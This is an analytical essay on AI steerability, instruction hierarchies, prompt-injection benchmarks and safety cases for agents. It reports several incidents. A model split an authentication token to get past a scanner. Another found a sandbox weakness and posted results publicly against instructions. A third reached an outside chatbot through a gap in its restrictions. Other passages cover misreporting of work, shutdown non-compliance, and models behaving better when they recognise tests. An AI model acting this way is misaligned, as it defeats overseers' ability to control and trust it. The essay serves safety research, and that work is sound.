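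Making a model's chain of thought more steerable could make the system harder to oversee, so it isn't clear that developers should want this. A model that can't alter its reasoning on request would probably also find it hard to disguise that reasoning from a monitor. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra lists the controllability of the chain of thought among its tests of monitoring under adversarial conditions, which suggests a similar concern.

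### Which instructions have become more effective?

Steerability hasn't consistently risen or fallen with capability. It has probably risen for instructions about the final output, such as its format, language or style. The losses that Fu and colleagues found in 2025 were in small open models, and later researchers report repairing them. OpenAI's claim that its newest model follows directions more closely also suggests improvement, though it is a company's description of its own product.

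The evidence suggests that models got worse at staying within their authorised scope between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at least with the normal safeguards off, with no clear recovery since. Honest reporting of obstacles got worse between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unknown whether compliance with stop instructions has improved or declined, because the published tests cover mostly 2025 models and their results vary so much with wording that comparing generations would require identical prompts.

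The three kinds of training may explain this pattern. A user or a checking program can see at once whether a report has the right headings, so training can reward correct headings. Only someone who inspects the record of the agent's actions can see whether it entered a forbidden folder or left an obstacle out of its summary. If this explanation is right, developers could make agents obey limits on scope more reliably by rewarding how they do a job as well as the result. The checks would need to catch enough of the breaches, and an agent that recognises a check may behave well only while it is running.

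## Authorised and unauthorised steering

A shop might tell its AI customer-service agent never to refund more than £50. If a customer writes that the limit no longer applies and the agent refunds £500, most measures of steerability would count this as a success, because the agent followed an instruction quickly and exactly. But the shop has lost control of its refunds. If the agent always obeys the latest message, whoever sent it, any customer can override the shop's instructions.

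*Authorised steering* is steering by people entitled to direct the system. *Unauthorised steering* is steering by anyone else, or towards behaviour that the system's rules disallow. The same person can do both. For example, a customer may be entitled to ask for a refund but not to raise the refund limit. Hoscilowicz argues that safety requires authorised steering to work, because builders must be able to make a system stop or refuse, and that security requires unauthorised steering to fail. Achieving both is difficult because the same inputs often serve both kinds of steering.

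### One short suffix in each direction

Hoscilowicz's experiment shows how little it can take to push a model either way. It concerns *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that systems with very different goals will adopt the same intermediate strategies, such as avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. The experiment uses 76 written scenarios from an existing benchmark, InstrumentalEval, covering six kinds of behaviour, including shutdown evasion, self-replication and deception.

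The models were six versions of Qwen3, with 4 or 30 billion parameters. Each size had a base version trained only to predict text, an "instruct" version trained to follow instructions, and a "thinking" version trained to reason at length. Each model answered each scenario with one of two short suffixes added to the prompt. One suffix put uninterrupted completion of the objective first and encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act. The other required transparency and compliance with human overrides.

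GPT-5.2 then labelled every answer. An answer counted as convergent if it proposed or endorsed one of the power-preserving strategies. The other labels were for ordinary answers, refusals on safety grounds, and unusable text, which Hoscilowicz left out of the percentages. The measure of steerability is the difference between the two convergence rates, in percentage points:

Δ = Conv(suffix for) − Conv(suffix against)

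Hoscilowicz calls Δ the "steerability gap", but Vafa and colleagues use that name for an unrelated measure, so "convergence gap" is clearer here.

| Qwen3 model | Convergent, suffix for (%) | Refused, suffix for (%) | Convergent, suffix against (%) | Refused, suffix against (%) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 65.91 | 0.00 | 23.53 | 0.00 | 42.38 |
| 4B instruct | 71.83 | 11.27 | 4.23 | 5.63 | 67.60 |
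| 4B thinking | 81.69 | 5.63 | 9.86 | 2.82 | 71.83 |
| 30B base | 60.00 | 0.00 | 25.35 | 2.82 | 34.65 |
| 30B instruct | 81.69 | 12.68 | 2.82 | 19.72 | 78.87 |
| 30B thinking | 73.24 | 9.86 | 4.23 | 21.13 | 69.01 |

The base models had the smallest gaps, and the tuned models shifted further in both directions. Training a model to follow instructions apparently made it more responsive to both the suffix that restrained it and the one with the opposite effect.

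### What the counts can support

Hoscilowicz set out to test the idea of *control collapse*, in which interventions that used to suppress a bad behaviour stop working as models become more capable. In the abstract, Hoscilowicz stresses that the larger tuned models had lower convergence rates than the smaller ones with the restraining suffix, at 2.82 against 4.23 per cent for the instruct versions and 4.23 against 9.86 per cent for the thinking versions.

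These differences amount to only a few answers. Every rate for the four tuned models fits a count out of 71, and none fits a count out of 76. The paper mentions unusable answers only for the base models, so it is unclear what happened to the other five scenarios. Out of 71, 2.82 per cent is two answers and 4.23 per cent is three, so the instruct models differ by one answer. The smaller thinking model gave seven convergent answers and the larger gave three. If both had the same underlying rate, ten such answers would split at least that unevenly by chance about a third of the time.

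Hoscilowicz also warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few percentage points, so the experiment doesn't show that larger models are easier to restrain. It is evidence against the idea that control drops sharply as models grow from 4 to 30 billion parameters, though both models are small by current standards.

The main effect is far too large to be due to chance. The 30B instruct model gave 58 convergent answers with one suffix and two with the other. Refusals rose only from 9 to 14, so the model mostly changed how it did the task rather than declining it. The small base model's figures are less reliable. Its rate of 65.91 per cent is only consistent with 29 out of 44 answers, which suggests that over a third of its answers were unusable. Its two rates may therefore come from different sets of scenarios.

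The labels are harder to interpret. A language model assigned them, which Hoscilowicz names as a limitation. Each label also describes a single written answer, and Li and colleagues showed that an agent can accept a restriction in writing and then break it. The high rates also need careful interpretation, because a suffix that tells the model to preserve its ability to act comes close to requesting the behaviour that GPT-5.2 was used to detect. A model that complies may have no tendency of its own to avoid shutdown. Hoscilowicz does not claim that it does, and treats the labels only as descriptions of outputs.

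Both suffixes also appeared in the same place in the prompt, so the models had no way to distinguish the authorised suffix from the unauthorised one.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

Developers try to supply that missing information with an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of instruction sources. Later researchers credit the idea to a 2024 paper by Wallace and others. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a version from that paper that ranks the system instruction first, the user's messages second, and tool output last. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

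According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and others trained models to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher ones and to ignore those that conflicted. For example, if a system instruction limits an assistant to cooking, the assistant should shorten its recipes when a user asks but should not give tax advice. A model that learned only to distrust users would wrongly refuse to shorten the recipes.

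Tool output ranks last because an agent reads a lot of text that its operator didn't write. A web page, an email or a product description can contain a sentence addressed to the agent. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Under the ranking, the agent can use retrieved text as information for its task but should not let that text change the task. But the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each source begins, and how reliably it follows those markers depends on its training.

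OpenAI sets out its ranking in the Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave, last revised on 29 October 2026. As Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises it, OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within both. The ranking also applies to the document's own policies. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, users can have the model mock them, because the policy against abuse is a default they can override, but they can't get help making a bomb, because the rule against that is one of a few that neither users nor developers can lift.

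The October revision left this structure essentially unchanged, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, but added several provisions that bear on control. It lists manipulation by third parties as a source of risk. Under the revision, the model should support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and should not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden work. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. That would rule out one possible excuse for the attacks AISI saw GPT-6 Astra carry out in a simulated network.

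Ranking by source doesn't help when the conflicting instructions come from one person. Mowshowitz discusses a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should check first, but place the order if the user explicitly cancels the earlier instruction. Mowshowitz would like people to be able to bind themselves more firmly than that. The later request counts as authorised only if the user may override their earlier instruction, which OpenAI's rule allows.

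Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is a written constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Good character may help a model in cases that no rule covers, but an outsider can more easily check whether a model followed a ranking.

A ranking also doesn't settle whether the people at the top deserve to be there. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz observed that whoever holds the highest level in an earlier version of OpenAI's document can change all the other rules. The model would treat their steering as authorised, whatever their aims.

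### How often models keep to the ranking

OpenAI acknowledged when it published the revision that its current models do not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work at the AI security company HiddenLayer, measured how often 32 model configurations follow the ranking when instructions conflict.

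In one set of tests, the system instruction imposes a rule, such as a ban on a word or tool, and the user asks for something that would break it. In another, the user sets an ordinary task, and text returned by a tool contains an instruction the user never gave. Some of these tests run in simulated workplaces, where the model chooses its own tools and its actions have lasting effects. Every model went through all 2,323 conflict scenarios five times. A model passes if it keeps to the higher-ranked requirement, even if it fails to finish the task. The table shows pass rates for selected models.

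| Model | Operator's rule against user's request (%) | User's task against tool output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

In comparison tests without a conflict, the averages were 96.6 and 98.3 per cent, so few of the failures happened because the models couldn't follow the instructions. An operator can't assume that a model which resists users will also resist instructions in tool output. Grok 4.20 usually kept to the operator's rules when a user pushed against them, but it followed instructions in tool output in more than a third of the tests.

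Compliance also varied with the type of requirement. Models obeyed a system instruction banning one particular tool in 89.5 per cent of tests, but obeyed one banning all tools in only 53.2 per cent. An operator who wants no tool calls would do better to have the scaffold withhold the tools than to rely on the instruction.

Instructions in tool output changed the form of the answer, such as its language, about half the time. Unauthorised actions were less common. Models avoided closing other customers' support tickets in 94 per cent of the relevant tests, but they resisted instructions to misreport a tool's output in only 45.4 per cent of tests. Users would notice an answer in the wrong language but might have no way to detect a false summary.

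Firmer wording helped some models. Telling the model in the system instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent in a matched set of tests. A detailed warning about tool output raised Grok 4.20's score against instructions in that output from 31.0 to 88.9 per cent, while Qwen3 235B stayed at about 5 per cent. An operator can sometimes fix the problem in the prompt, but needs to test the particular model to know whether the fix works.

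These scores probably overstate how well the models resist attacks, because McCauley and colleagues generated the scenarios from fixed templates, whereas an attacker can keep adjusting an approach until it works. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score means it resisted everything in this collection. The models in the table are also older than the GPT-6 generation.

Training can improve the scores considerably. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI dataset for reinforcement learning on conflicts between instructions. During training, a program keeps generating new examples designed to defeat the current model. Training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, cutting its failures by more than 60 per cent. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent, and the model also became more helpful on general safety tests.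 The gain in helpfulness matters because a model can learn to pass such tests by refusing too much, as Guo and colleagues point out.

Models may not always learn this ranking, though. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier work in which models responded more to signs of authority and expertise in an instruction's wording than to its formal rank. Anyone can write in an authoritative tone, so a model that relies on tone will mistake an unauthorised person who writes that way for its operator.

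### When everyone can have the weights

A ranking restrains people who can only send text to a model. Once a developer releases a model's weights (its parameters), anyone with enough computing power can run a private copy and retrain it. They can also write the system instruction, which puts them above everyone else in the hierarchy. Gemma 4's weights are public, so its good scores in the table describe the copy Google released and may not hold for versions other people have modified.

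Hoscilowicz sees a dilemma for open-weight models. Builders need a model they can steer easily, but for now a released model that is easy for them to steer is also easy for attackers to steer, and attackers can remove its trained refusals by several known methods. Hoscilowicz suggests that if very capable open models remain this steerable, the greater danger may be large-scale misuse by people rather than AI that nobody can control.

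One proposed remedy is *unlearning*, which removes dangerous knowledge from the model instead of training the model not to reveal it. In the terms used earlier for image models, this reduces what the model can produce. It suits knowledge that hardly anyone needs for good purposes, but works less well for skills such as finding software flaws, which defenders use as much as attackers do.

Another is to release a model built so that retraining it to change one behaviour either fails or damages its other abilities. Hoscilowicz regards this as a deterrent and not a full defence. It would also obstruct honest customers who want to adapt the model. A third idea is to encrypt the parameters so that people can run the model but not read or edit them, but the necessary calculations are still orders of magnitude too slow for large models.

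According to Hoscilowicz, the only widely used way to keep authorised steerability high and unauthorised steerability lower is to withhold the weights and let people use the model through an interface. The provider can then watch for misuse and update its safeguards. Users can still try to misdirect the model with prompts, but they can't retrain it freely or edit its activations, methods that are usually easier and more effective than prompting.

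An interface also lets a provider give different people different powers. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 announces two levels of access for approved cyber defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for security work that the system's owner has authorised. Someone without approval who sends the same request would not get the same access. This depends on the provider approving the right people and keeping the weights from being stolen.

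### Language agents for malicious designers

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case for language agents set aside catastrophes that people cause on purpose. Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, argues that these are where the trouble lies. The argument has three premises:

- Language agents make it easier to align AI systems with people's intentions.
- If so, they also make it easier to align AI systems with intentions that are likely to harm humanity.
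- If so, harmful systems become more likely, and the use of language agents will probably do more harm than good.

Yum takes the first premise from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves. Criminal groups and governments that want to control their populations might use language agents for harm, but so might careless or misinformed people who don't recognise a goal as harmful. The belief that alignment has become easy could encourage them even if it is false. Readable plans might help them too, because an organisation that wants a dangerous weapon might hesitate to use a system it doesn't understand, but go ahead if it can inspect the agent's reasoning for mistakes.

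Yum gives three reasons to expect the harm to outweigh the good, and describes them as speculative. First, some harms, such as human extinction through an engineered disease, are irreversible, while no benefit is permanent in the same way. Second, useful systems such as cancer detectors have to pass tests and satisfy regulators, while criminals ignore these requirements. Third, benefits need constant upkeep, while harms such as a new weapon are hard to undo. Yum compares the situation to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which nuclear weapons are easy to make, so no ban could have worked.

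Yum doubts that developers can prevent misuse by restricting language agents to responsible users or training models to refuse malicious goals, because hackers steal software, untrustworthy people pose as trustworthy ones, and users have repeatedly got round existing safeguards. Yum also rejects the objection that malicious alignment adds little danger because misaligned AI is already dangerous. Yum argues that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, for example by mistranslating a name, whereas a system that faithfully pursues a destructive goal will almost always be dangerous.

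Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, accepts that misuse is a serious risk and that reducing the risk of misalignment may increase it. But he denies that Yum has shown the overall effect of language agents to be negative. Yum weighs a list of good outcomes of AI against a list of bad ones, and many of these outcomes, such as cancer detection and surveillance, depend on technology that is coming anyway. He argues that Yum should instead consider how much language agents change the probability of each outcome compared with a world in which nobody adopts an alignment strategy. Yum's list of bad outcomes also omits a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which language agents are supposed to make less likely.

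An invented example shows why the omission matters. Suppose that without language agents the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent from loss of control and 3 per cent from misuse. If language agents reduce the first figure to 2 per cent and double the second to 6 per cent, the total falls from about 13 to 8 per cent. They would have to raise the risk from misuse above 11 per cent to increase the total. Yum gives no estimate of either change.

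Kirk-Giannini also replies that the systems that mistranslate names are simple, while the worry about misalignment is that advanced agents will competently do something nobody intended. The agents that broke into real outside systems during security tests in 2026 are closer to his description than to Yum's.

Kirk-Giannini seems right that the argument doesn't establish its conclusion, but the second premise deserves more attention than he gives it. It assumes that whatever makes a system easier for its rightful operator to steer makes it equally easy for everyone else to steer. For a model behind an interface, whether this holds depends on the provider's safeguards, and GPT-5-Mini's training suggests that obedience to the operator can rise while obedience to others falls. The premise is much harder to reject for a model with public weights. Somebody who builds a harmful agent on a private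 copy is its operator, so an instruction hierarchy would make the agent more obedient to that person.

### Two scores instead of one

Hoscilowicz's convergence gap adds together two changes that an operator would want to keep apart. With a third rate, Conv(none), for the same prompts without a suffix, it could be split:

Δ = [Conv(for) − Conv(none)] + [Conv(none) − Conv(against)]

If an attacker uses the suffix that encourages power-preserving behaviour and the operator uses the one that discourages it, the first bracket measures unauthorised steerability and the second measures authorised steerability. One hypothetical model gives convergent answers 75 per cent of the time without a suffix or with the attacker's, and 5 per cent with the operator's. Another gives them 5 per cent of the time without a suffix or with the operator's, and 75 per cent with the attacker's. Both have a gap of 70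 points between the two suffixes, but the first model's gap comes from the operator reducing the behaviour and the second's from the attacker increasing it. Hoscilowicz reports no rate without a suffix, so nobody can tell which of these two models the Qwen3 models resemble.

Separate suffixes still don't show what happens when the operator and an attacker steer at once. To find out, a tester would put the operator's instruction in the system instruction and the attacker's in a user message or a tool's output, then record how often the model follows the operator's instead of the attacker's. McCauley and colleagues do this, and they also run comparison tests without a conflict, which a model that ignored everybody would fail. A model that obeyed everybody would fail the conflict tests. Averaging the two results would hide this difference again.

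The two scores also need different statistics. An operator cares how often an instruction works on the first try, so an average is informative. An attacker can usually try again and needs to succeed only once. GPT-5-Mini failed 5.9 per cent of the time after its extra training. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 70 per cent of the time. A fair measure of unauthorised steerability would therefore include how many attempts the attacker had and whether each could build on the last.

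It would also specify the outcome, because an operator may want to let strangers do some things. Anyone on a factory floor can press the emergency stop, and a shop might reasonably let any customer halt a refund that looks wrong, since the refund is easy to restart. But a stranger who could stop an agent that keeps a hospital's records available could do real harm.

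## What a safety argument from steerability would need

A developer might argue that a coding agent that edits customer databases is safe to sell because its operators can always tell it to stop. Good scores for following stop instructions would support only part of that argument. The operators also have to know what harm to look for, notice it in time, and have some reason to think that the next version of the agent will obey as well as this one.

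### The parts of a safety argument

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power set out this kind of reasoning in a document known as a *safety case*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the coding agent, the main parts might be:

- *Claim*: the agent will permanently destroy customer data less than once in ten years.
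- *Reasoning*: a member of staff will see the agent starting to delete records and stop it before the loss becomes permanent.
- *Evidence*: the results of tests in which staff had to spot and stop deletions, and records of past incidents.
- *Conditions of use*: the agent works for at most eight hours at a time, on a database with hourly backups, while someone is on duty.

If the company starts running the agent overnight with nobody on duty, the argument no longer covers it, although the agent itself hasn't changed.

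Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically. In its sketches of safety cases, it asks instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that gives an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or release. It isn't enough for them to point out that nobody has found a serious failure.

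### Control, trust and a circular argument

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and others sorted safety arguments for advanced AI into four kinds. An *inability* argument is that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if nobody restrained it. A *control* argument is that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if the system tried to cause one. A *trustworthiness* argument is that the system could cause a catastrophe but will behave as intended. A *deference* argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers whose advice people have good reason to believe.

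An argument from steerability combines control and trustworthiness. It relies on control if code outside the model stops the agent, and on trustworthiness if the agent stops because its model has learned to obey.

A safety argument from steerability can be circular if it relies on instructions to stop an agent that is already disobeying them. If an agent ignores a limit on which systems it may enter, it may ignore an instruction to leave for the same reason. For harms that come from disobedience, the developer needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent obeying. Instructions are a better remedy for misunderstandings, because a correction gives the agent information it lacked.

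### What OpenAI has started to require

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

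According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. In their performance reviews, the managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case and any incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

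Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The same month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* emphasised different safeguards for each stage of a model's development and use. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). When its own staff start using a model, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that models in internal use have more access to the internet, company messages and code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment at that stage. Evidence that a model obeys therefore matters most once the model leaves the sandbox.

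### The argument in five steps

For one system in one stated use, an argument from steerability has to establish all of the following:

1. The developer has listed the harmful outcomes.
2. For each outcome, an authorised person can give an instruction that prevents it.
3. The system obeys that instruction, with a stated reliability, in every state it will meet.
4. Someone notices the danger in time to give the instruction.
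5. The system goes on obeying after updates, and when other people try to steer it.

### Which harms, and which instructions?

Developers can draw up the list of harms from past incidents, an analysis of what the agent's tools can do, and testers' attempts to make the agent do damage. No amount of testing can show that the list is complete, though an incident of an unlisted kind would show that it wasn't.

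OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company saw failures that its existing tests had missed, and paused access. In one case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem, and tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

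Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself, so an agent can get around a list of forbidden actions. A list of forbidden outcomes, such as "obtains other people's private work", would have covered this case.

The developer then has to show that each harm has an instruction that would prevent it, and that the system is in a safe state after obeying. One harm that no instruction could prevent in time would refute this. Publication is a difficult case because stopping the system can't undo it. OpenAI had the same model work on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's own instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI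 quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

By then, a stop instruction would have been useless. The instruction OpenAI gave at the start could have prevented the leak, but the model didn't follow it.

### Will the system obey?

The evidence on obedience is mixed. In the shutdown tests, some models stopped every time under one wording but often failed to stop under another. Models also exceeded their permitted scope in simulated networks. A failure rate above the stated figure would refute this step. So would a single state in which the instruction repeatedly fails, if the system will encounter that state in use.

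Long tasks may contain many such states. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. When it trained the new model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer. So an agent's obedience depends on how far into a task it is. Developers can improve this, but results from short tasks don't establish that an agent will obey throughout long ones.

A developer can stop a model without relying on the model at all. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can cut off any of its research jobs. As Raj explains, each job has an identity number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number still has permission. Once somebody withdraws permission, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay comes from storing recent permissions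 to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the software refuses every request.

This is a much stronger basis for a claim about every state, because the stop works the same way whatever the model is doing. Engineers can inspect a small amount of ordinary code and test what happens when each part fails. But Control Room can only end a job, not redirect it, and OpenAI has so far installed it only in its research systems. It also stops only the model's output, so a program the agent had already started on another machine could presumably keep running.

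### Will anyone notice in time?

An instruction prevents a harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect < time until the harm is irreversible

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. About an hour could therefore pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause, which is as long as the other model took to find the weakness in its sandbox.

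OpenAI's response to an incident in September was slower than the targets. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

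The guidelines OpenAI published the following week call for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. That rule alone would not have helped in September, because somebody did acknowledge the alert. A safer rule would pause the run unless a reviewer explicitly cleared it to continue. Control Room makes instructions take effect sooner, but it does not help people notice problems or decide how to respond.

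The weakest part of the argument can easily be the claim that staff will notice dangerous runs in time. If they catch 90 per cent of those runs in time and the system then obeys them in 99.9 per cent of cases, they prevent 89.9 per cent of the harms. Perfect obedience would raise that to only 90 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring can improve. OpenAI replayed a small set of jobs in which its long-running model had misbehaved, this time with a monitor that followed the whole job. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. In one miss, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out first. A safety case should rate misses by the harm they could have caused as well as the harm they did cause.

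Monitoring may also get harder as models improve. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. The requirements for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that this gets harder as capability grows. Altman and Brockman also argue that people could lose control even of a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. The operators might then not know which instructions to give, even if the system obeyed all of them.

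### Will it still obey after an update?

A developer can support this step by repeating the same tests on every version. It can't simply carry over old results, because a new version may behave worse than the last. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at asking permission before continuing with tasks. OpenAI's tests caught this decline and it decided not to release the model, but the tests might have missed a smaller decline.

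The system also has to keep obeying its operators when somebody else tries to steer it. The model that posted its results on GitHub read and followed a page of instructions from someone other than its operator, even though nobody had attacked it. A claim that the system resists deliberate attacks has to specify how many attempts and how much access the attacker gets, and one successful attack within those limits refutes it.

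### What 1,000 clean trials are worth

Suppose a tester gives an instruction 1,000 times and the system obeys every time. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 trials, this gives a limit of about 0.3 per cent, the same as in Google DeepMind's shutdown tests. If operators run the system a million times a day and every run depends on the instruction, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 3,000 failures a day.

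A million runs a day is 365 million a year. To show that the expected number of failures is below one a year, the tester would need roughly 1.1 billion trials without a failure, or three years' worth of normal use. If each trial were an eight-hour job, the test would take about a million years of machine time. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 1.7 billion trials.

The calculation depends on how often the system needs the instruction. A limit on scope applies in every run, so every run is a chance to break it. An emergency stop might be needed in only one run in 10,000, or 100 times a day. If it were needed 100 times a day and failed 0.3 per cent of the time, it would fail about 110 times a year. About 110,000 trials without a failure would be enough to show that the expected number is below one a year. A safety case should therefore specify what counts as an opportunity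 to fail, as well as how often failures occur.

### When 1,000 trials are really 20

Tests of AI systems are rarely independent. A tester who writes 20 scenarios and rewords each one 50 times has 1,000 trials. But if the rewording doesn't change the system's behaviour, the 1,000 trials contain no more information than 20, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3 to 13.9 per cent.

Usually the rewordings matter a little. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 for no correlation to 1 for identical results. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 trials count as about 93 independent trials, which gives a bound of roughly 3 per cent. When every trial succeeds, the tester can't estimate ρ from the results, because there are no failures to compare.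 The value of ρ then has to come from other tests or an assumption.

Failures in use can also be correlated, since a million copies of the same model may all read the same faulty update to a popular tool on the same morning. An expected rate of one failure a year could mean a single failure most years, or none for centuries and then thousands at once. Operators could probably cope with the first pattern but not the second.

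Larger samples don't help if they leave out the situations in which the system fails. Suppose 1 per cent of real jobs last more than ten hours, and the agent ignores a restriction in a fifth of those but never in shorter ones. A million real jobs would include about 2,000 failures, but a test made up of one-hour jobs would find none, even with a billion trials. Cheng and colleagues' guarantees have the same limit.

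### Evidence from inside the model

Knowing why a model obeys could support claims about its behavior in untested states. Suppose researchers found a pattern of activations that carried a stop instruction. They might show that the model kept working when they removed the pattern and stopped when they restored it. They could then check whether the pattern persisted through a forty-hour job or a very long document. To make a convincing case, they would have to predict which runs would fail. If a model kept working with the pattern intact, their explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

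Such evidence would also make each clean trial more informative. Suppose it left two possibilities that seemed equally likely: a sound mechanism that fails once in a billion uses, or a fragile one that fails once in 1,000. A fragile mechanism would pass 1,000 trials about 37 per cent of the time, so after 1,000 clean trials the chance that the mechanism was fragile would still be 27 per cent. After 10,000 clean trials, it would be about 0.005 per cent. The simple bound could exclude only failure rates above 0.03 per cent after the same test. The improvement comes entirely from ruling out every failure rate between these two, and the research on the model's internals would have to justify that step.

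Nobody appears to have published an explanation this complete for a leading model, but developers do use activations for monitoring. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI runs classifiers on them at every token a model produces and passes possible problems to automated investigators, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work being monitored. Such a classifier may detect problems that the text doesn't show, but it can't establish that the model will obey when someone intervenes.

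### When the model recognises the test

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising tests.

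If a model obeys in every test it recognises and fails in a share f of the others, and it recognises a share t of the tests, the measured failure rate is

(1 − t) · f

If a model never fails when it recognises a test but fails 1 per cent of the time otherwise, and it recognises 90 per cent of tests, the measured failure rate is 0.1 per cent. In real work that it never mistakes for a test, the rate is ten times higher. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. If the model recognised 900 of those trials as tests, only the other 100 are informative about real use, and the bound rises to about 3 per cent.

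Testers can't reliably discard the trials that the model recognised as tests, because it may recognise a test without showing any sign of it. The problem has probably grown since 2025, judging by the signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block further progress. The guidelines also recommend hiding the model's written reasoning from the automated graders used in training, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring. A blocking threshold gives developers a reason to make their tests more realistic, but it could also tempt them to train models not to say when they recognise a test. The models would still recognise tests, and developers would lose the warning.

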